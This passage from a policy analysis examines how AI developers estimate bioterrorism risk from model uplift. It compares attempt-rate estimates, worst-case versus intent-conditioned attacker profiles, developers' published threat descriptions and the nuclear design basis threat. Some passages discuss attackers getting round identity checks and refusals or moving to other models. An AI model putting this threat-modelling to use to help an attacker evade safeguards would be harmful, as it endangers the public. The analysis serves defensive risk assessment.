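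Righetti's figures imply that the United States has about 5,700 capable biology PhDs, close to Sharkey's count, and about 33,000 other capable people. Montague would presumably exclude most people in both groups. Righetti and Montague differ partly because Righetti assumes attackers would buy their own equipment, so they wouldn't need unsupervised access to an employer's laboratory.

If the rest of the world has two and a half times as many capable people as the United States, the ratio Righetti assumes for PhDs, and capable people everywhere attempt attacks at his rate for PhDs, the annual risk is about 0.17% using Sharkey's count and about 0.001% using Montague's. The first figure matches the model's starting point for all groups together. On Montague's count, the risk today would be negligible for any plausible rate of attempts. AI could supply the missing technical knowledge but not an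 unwatched laboratory, so one of Montague's two largest obstacles would remain for anyone who depended on an employer's equipment.

### Which estimate matters most

The rate of trying is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an epidemic happens. Righetti's 90% range for biology PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million, a 100-fold spread. The spread is tenfold for their laboratory success and fourfold for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. If the inputs vary independently, the rate of trying accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty in the PhDs' contribution, measured on a logarithmic scale.

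The next table shows how the result changes with different rates and every other input held at the values in the first table.

| Rates of trying | Annual risk before uplift | After uplift | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's values | 0.17% | 1.4% | 8 times |
| No increase in trying after uplift | 0.17% | 0.8% | 5 times |
| Biology PhDs a tenth as likely to try as science graduates | 0.05% | 1.1% | 21 times |
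| The appendix's 0.001 per million for everyone without a PhD, doubled after uplift | 0.12% | 0.3% | 2.4 times |

The third row applies the usual claim to attempts with a virus. The risk before uplift falls by two thirds, but the risk after uplift falls by less than a fifth, because the later risk comes mostly from people without PhDs. Whether trained biologists are more or less inclined to try therefore matters much more for explaining why attacks are rare today than for estimating the danger after a large uplift.

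The fourth row matters more for AI policy. If people without PhDs hardly ever try to make a virus, teaching them how adds little risk, and biology PhDs still account for about 80% of the risk after uplift. The increase would then be about 1,700 deaths a year instead of 12,000, using the median death toll. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti concludes that his scenarios meet this definition, but 1,700 deaths a year would barely meet it.

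His own tests show that skill and intent compound each other. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rose, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of trying rose, to one per million. If both rose together, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

Sharkey and Montague disagree about skill and access, and researchers could narrow that disagreement by testing people. The dispute about intent is harder to settle. Righetti expects future work to reduce uncertainty about intent less than the other uncertainties, though he thinks government agencies with private information may be able to do more.

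### How much weight such judgements can bear

Forecasters can check their skill only if they learn the outcome, and for rare attacks they hardly ever do. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an epidemic attack at 0.1% and another at 1%. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of ten years without an attack, and the second a 90% chance. Such a decade would therefore give little reason to prefer the first estimate, even though the second is ten times higher.

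Earlier forecasts of terrorism give little reason for confidence in this kind of estimate. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Such an attack did occur if al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs count, but the experts may have had something worse in mind. Righetti also points out that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. A model can show where such a disagreement comes from, but it can't establish whose inputs are right.

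The laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check forecasts on part of the question. Most were far too high, though Parry and colleagues found that the superforecasters came closer than the specialists. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved much closer together once forecasters had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. This agreement is not independent evidence, because people who read the same trial and the same forecasts can easily make the same mistake.

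The trial tested forecasts of laboratory skill, but no comparable test exists for forecasts of intent. Experts in growing viruses have no special knowledge of how often people want to start an epidemic, and some of the survey answers on that question were implausible. Righetti reports that two respondents' answers implied that one person in 1,000 would spend a month on an epidemic weapon in 2026. Among the 150,000 biology PhDs he considers, that would be 150 people a year.

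Estimates like these are useful for identifying which assumptions matter and for catching contradictions, such as an assumed rate of attempts that implies dozens nobody recorded. They are much less reliable as probabilities. The difference between Righetti's 1% and the reviewers' 0.6% means almost nothing, and even the difference between 1% and 0.3% depends on a rate of intent for which he gives two values 30 times apart. A company or government that relied on the 1% figure should check whether it would make the same decision at 0.1% and at 10%, roughly the range Righetti gives.

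## Whether AI assessments should assume a fully determined attacker

Estimates of how many people would try to start an epidemic differ so widely that an AI developer may prefer not to rely on one. It can instead assume worst-case motivation, meaning that the attacker is fully determined, however rare such people may be, and test only whether its model would make that person capable of an attack. The alternative is an intent-conditioned profile, which covers the attacker's skill and resources, how common the motive is, how long it lasts and how firmly the attacker prefers one kind of weapon.

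### How current documents describe attackers

Published descriptions of attackers usually cover skill and resources in some detail and motive in a word or two. In 2024 Sophie Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sorted potential misusers of biology into novices, highly skilled individuals and two tiers of groups. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies these tiers to tests of 18 AI models. It defines novices as having less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home, and highly skilled individuals as having postdoctoral expertise and limited access to facilities. The entry for novices includes the word "motivated", but the entry for highly skilled individuals does not.

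Rose and her colleagues also judged which tiers would gain from a given AI ability. They expected help with laboratory troubleshooting to give significant uplift to novices, highly skilled individuals and the less capable tier of groups. But working out whose gain matters most also requires knowing how many people in each tier would attack.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidelines on AI misuse in January 2025. Righetti drew on the draft's criteria for a table of threat scenarios. The attackers range from a few people with at most an undergraduate degree and $10,000 to $1 million, to a world-class team with as much as $10 billion. A separate column distinguishes deliberate release from accidents and from threats meant to coerce a government, but it doesn't cover how much attackers want a weapon or how long they would work to get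 one.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers as they stood in April 2026. The table gives examples.

| Developer | Skill and resources | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Only the general term "threat actors" |
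| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background; an expert | "Terrorists" |
| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors, alone or in groups | "Incentivized" |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience | "Determined" |
| Magic | For cyberattacks, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million | "Malicious" |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | No description | No description |

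None of the descriptions Zhang collected covers how common the motive is or how strongly the attacker prefers one weapon. Magic's description, which sets a limit of three months, comes closest to covering persistence. Most of these companies assume worst-case motivation without saying so or defending it.

Zhang proposes a standard profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The profile omits motive because he set out to classify attackers' capacities. Time horizon is the closest attribute to motive. He based its tiers partly on a study of American terrorism cases in which a quarter of the plots with usable dates took 20 days or less and a quarter took 286 days or more. But his top tier begins at six months, so it groups someone who would give up after seven months with someone who would work for seven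 years.

Motive still affects Zhang's examples. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone in a shared university laboratory. Zhang describes this person as ideologically committed, but none of the six scores records that commitment. Another is a criminal group of five, which he gives a time horizon of less than a week because it wants quick money. The scores alone don't show that the group might have kept going for a larger reward.

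Broader risk models also include little detail about intent. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) follows Sandberg and Nelson in describing a chain of steps that begins with an "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious" intention, but developers' tests start at a later step. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes intent among seven dimensions of risk but allows it only two values, intentional and unintentional. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers describe an attacker to a language model and prompt it to estimate the chances of a cyberattack by that attacker. If the description leaves out motive, the estimate depends on whatever motive the language model assumes, which readers can't check.

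### Why a developer might assume the worst

Intent is hard to observe. Chan and colleagues point out that biological weapons and ordinary research use overlapping materials and technology, which makes harmful misuse hard to tell from useful work. Anthropic was unsure of the intentions of some of the scientists whose accounts it closed. Chin lists identity checks on customers among the measures against intentional misuse, but these checks don't show what a customer intends.

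Intent can also change while a model is still in use. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhang stresses that developers cannot withdraw these models, monitor their use or repair their safeguards after release. A developer that releases one this year must therefore allow for people who will first want to kill in 2030. The argument is weaker if better open models are available by then, because the old one would give those people little extra help.

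Another reason to assume a fully determined attacker is that one such person may be enough to carry out a mass killing. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the few hundred virologists from top programmes have not wanted to create a pandemic, but that the chance of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if AI gave their skills to hundreds of millions of people. This treats access to a chatbot as equivalent to skill, and the laboratory trial with beginners found that they are very different. Even so, a group that large would probably include a few very determined people, whom a test of typical users would miss.

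How determined an attacker is assumed to be can also change a test's result. Zhang asks whether a developer should count a model as dangerous if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in 100. If a model gives a correct answer 3% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 14% in five attempts and 95% in 100. Someone who stops after five attempts will probably conclude that the model can't help. But a persistent attacker must recognise a correct answer among about 97 wrong ones, which is much quicker for a hacker than for a beginner in biology. Assuming worst-case motivation is therefore more realistic for cyberattacks than for pathogens.

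Finally, assuming a determined attacker prevents developers from choosing their own estimate of how many users intend mass killing. Developers have a commercial interest in believing that few of their users are dangerous, and they could otherwise pick an estimate low enough to justify releasing almost any model.

### Attackers who respond to defences

In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies criticised the Department of Homeland Security's method for estimating bioterrorism risk. The department used an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability on each branch, and experts supplied the probabilities for terrorists' choices, such as which agent they would use. The committee objected that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who observe defences and adjust their plans. It recommended modelling their decisions as attempts to achieve their goals.

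The estimated benefit of a defense can depend heavily on whether attackers would switch agents in response. Suppose that an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people, an attack with agent B would kill 800, and 70% of attackers would choose A. The average toll is 940. If a new vaccine makes A useless but 70% of attackers still choose it, the average falls to 240, a drop of about 74%. If they all switch to B, it falls only to 800, a drop of about 15%.

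A developer could make a similar mistake with AI safeguards by counting a blocked request as a prevented attack, although the user could take the request to another company's model, as the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did. The rate of attempts may also rise as a weapon becomes easier to make, as Righetti assumes, so an analyst can't measure it once and apply it to every later model.

The committee's criticism is a good reason to distrust fixed rates of intent, but it doesn't support every worst-case assumption about motivation. Assuming that someone will make a virus whatever happens leaves out adaptation. If DNA suppliers started asking questions, an adaptive attacker might give up on biology and buy a rifle instead, much as Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin. A model of adaptive attackers therefore needs to include their preferences and the other weapons available to them.

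### What the assumption conceals

An assessment that assumes a fully determined attacker treats the same gain in skill as equally dangerous in every group. If AI enabled an extra ten in every 100 people to make a virus in a laboratory, Righetti's figures for group size, success outside the laboratory and the rate of trying imply about 0.003 more capable attempts a year among biology PhDs and 0.02 more among science graduates. The gain among graduates is more than six times as dangerous because there are so many more of them, even though each PhD is ten times as likely to try. Profiles of one determined graduate and one determined PhD would leave out both the size of each group and how often its members try.

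A test that assumes a fully determined attacker may also stop distinguishing between models. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could assist moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible". If every new model fails the test, the result no longer helps a developer decide which safeguards to add or whether one release is riskier than another.

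Many developers already make assumptions about intent when they choose which skill level to worry about. A company that designs its safeguards mainly for novices assumes that most dangerous people are novices. Google DeepMind states a related assumption explicitly. Its framework, as Zhang quotes it, describes the people likely to gain most in biology and similar fields as unlikely to be able to steal a well-protected model. That may be true, but it is a claim about which traits occur together in real attackers, and a profile built by assuming the worst about each attacker separately can't test it.

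Safeguards designed for novices may let skilled users through. A company might block detailed virology questions from the public but answer them for scientists who prove where they work. Ivins would have passed such a check. Participants at the National Academies workshop distinguished insiders, who already have access and knowledge, from lone actors, who may have neither. They said that grievance, greed or extremism might motivate insiders. A developer could assume worst-case motivation and still cover insiders if it tests the safeguards that apply to verified scientists as well as those on the public version of its model.

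### The nuclear industry's design basis threat

To plan for attackers who might never come, regulators of nuclear power plants have long used a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant's security must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules describe well-trained and dedicated people "willing to kill or be killed", who may have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The commission keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. It tests each plant's guards with mock attacks at least once every three years.

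The commission requires this protection without first estimating how often such attackers will appear, so the design basis threat is a clear precedent for assuming worst-case motivation. But the commission limits the capability it assumes attackers have. Plant owners don't have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, and in 2007 the commission declined to require their security forces to be able to stop an aircraft attack. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the commission had set these limits. Commission staff had dropped some weapons from the proposed threat after industry objected. This gave the impression that the staff were considering what plants could afford as well as what terrorists might do.

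An AI developer that followed this model would still have to decide which attackers were plausible, but it would judge them by skill and resources. It could then test its safeguards by paying people to spend plenty of time trying to break them, just as mock attackers test a plant's fences and guards.

The comparison with nuclear plants is a weaker guide to how strict safeguards should be. A nuclear plant has few visitors and can search all of them. If an AI developer has a million biology users who each send one harmless request a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of those requests would block 10,000 a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous requests the filter would stop, which the design basis threat leaves out. Someone making a virus might also have to stay determined through a year of failures, while attackers who raid a plant need to do so only until the raid.

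### Determined testers first, rates of intent afterwards

A developer can use both approaches by first measuring what a fully determined person could do with the AI model, then estimating how many people would try and how long they would continue. Righetti's model largely follows this order.

The two stages overlap in the time an attacker spends on the work. If participants drop out of a trial and the analyst then applies a perseverance curve to the results, the analyst counts giving up twice. If pay and encouragement keep everyone to the end, the trial measures the success of determined people, and the analyst can adjust for dropout afterwards, provided the trial recorded when each person succeeded as well as whether they did.

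The table shows why timing matters, using invented success rates. The last row applies Righetti's perseverance curve.

| People who succeed | With the internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 months, if nobody gives up | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Within 6 months, if nobody gives up | 6% | 15% | 2.5 |
| Within 12 months, if nobody gives up | 12% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Within 12 months, allowing for people who give up | 1.8% | 4.6% | 2.5 |

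Assuming that attackers are fully determined overstates their chance of success here, at 20% instead of 4.6%. It also understates how much AI multiplies that chance, because many of the people who would work for a full year would have succeeded without AI. The assumption can therefore be less cautious than allowing for people who give up. A developer concerned only if AI at least doubled the chance of success would dismiss the year-long result for determined people, even though AI more than doubles the chance once the analysis includes people who give up.

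The final step is to account for how often people try. Nobody knows this rate, so an analyst can start by calculating how high it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a government wants extra safeguards if AI adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. With the gain in the last row of the table and Righetti's other figures for science graduates, the added risk reaches that level if about one graduate in 36 million starts an attempt each year. That rate is close to Righetti's central estimate, but his range extends about tenfold in either direction, so the added risk could be from roughly 0.01 to 1 percentage points a year.

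This calculation shows which disagreement matters, though it doesn't settle the decision. Someone who objects to the safeguards would have to argue that fewer than one graduate in 36 million would start, or that one of the other figures is too high. If another developer had tested its model on determined people in the same way, an analyst could compare the two models using the same rate for both.

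### One attacker described both ways

The following profile describes someone with a science degree outside biology who works alone, uses an ordinary chatbot, has no access to a professional laboratory and can spend up to $50,000. Zhang cites a study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less. The profile has two versions, which differ only in motive.

| Field | Worst-case profile | Intent-conditioned profile |
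|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm sought | As many deaths as possible | Ranges from causing panic to starting an epidemic, with an estimated share for each |
| Method preference | A contagious virus and nothing else | Usually the quickest workable weapon; an estimated one in 50 would choose a virus |
| Persistence | Works until the attack succeeds | Follows a perseverance curve, with about 8% still working after a year |
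| Fear of detection | Takes precautions but is never deterred | Often gives up after a warning, an identity check or a supplier's question |
| Willingness to die | Accepts infection and death | Varies; many want to survive or to protect their families |

A trial based on the worst-case profile would count only work on a virus that could spread widely. The intent-conditioned profile also covers people who mainly want to frighten others, and a crude poison might be enough for them. Several speakers at the National Academies workshop thought that attackers might choose biological agents for their psychological effect, since the agents are invisible and seem to strike without warning. A developer should also test whether its model helps with simpler agents, because a safeguard against epidemic viruses may not cover everyone interested in biology.

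In the worst-case test, every participant works towards the same weapon. The intent-conditioned test would also compare how much AI helps with other weapons. If it made explosives much easier to build and viruses only slightly easier, some people might switch from viruses to explosives, and a safeguard limited to virology would miss most of the added harm. Participants in such a trial should work on harmless substitutes, and their choices would reveal little about which weapons killers prefer, so the developer would have to estimate those preferences from case records and expert judgement.

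Both versions need testers who don't give up. In the worst-case version, their final success rate is the result, while in the other, the analyst adjusts that rate to account for attackers who would give up. The choice of version also affects which safeguards look useful. A refusal that delays a determined tester for two weeks may seem worthless in the worst-case version, but repeated delays could lead many less persistent people to quit. Safeguards that remove the fastest help may therefore be worth having even if a patient attacker can eventually get the same information elsewhere.

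Suppose an identity check stops four in ten ordinary would-be attackers because they fear arrest, but a determined attacker finds a way around it. A developer that tested only determined people would conclude that the check did nothing, while one that tested only ordinary users would miss the determined person who gets past it. The developer needs both results, along with an estimate of how many people would move to a service without checks.

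An attacker who accepts infection can skip precautions that would slow others down, but might fall ill before finishing. One who wants to survive would need extra help with safety, and might reject a contagious agent because it could reach their own family. Any ethical trial must require safe laboratory practice, so its participants work more like the second kind of attacker. The trial could therefore understate how quickly a suicidal attacker would progress, though it would also miss the failures caused by carelessness.

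Analysts should not simply multiply the shares in the intent-conditioned column, because the traits may be correlated. If one person in 50 would choose a virus and 8% would persist for a year, multiplying the two gives one person in 625. But people who choose such a difficult weapon may be unusually persistent. If all of them would persist for a year, the true figure would be one in 50, more than 12 times higher. People who are willing to die probably also fear arrest less, since someone who expects to die has less reason to fear prison. There is even less evidence on how these traits combine than on intent and skill.

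### Fixing the rates before the results

A developer that could choose its assumed rate of intent after seeing a worrying test result would be tempted to choose a low one. Zhang proposes that developers commit to attacker profiles before testing, as medical researchers register analysis plans before a trial, and that an outside body check whether they followed them. He applies this only to skill, resources and time. Extending it to motive would be more important, because the evidence there is weaker and leaves more room for convenient choices. A developer could commit in advance to low, central and high rates, and also report the result for a fully determined attacker, so outside readers could see whether its decision depended on the choice of rate.

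How much the high rate should count depends partly on whether the developer can tighten safeguards after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do so if it sees more attempts than it expected, but one that publishes the model's weights can't, so it has more reason to plan for the top of the range. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little or nothing about the attackers they have in mind.
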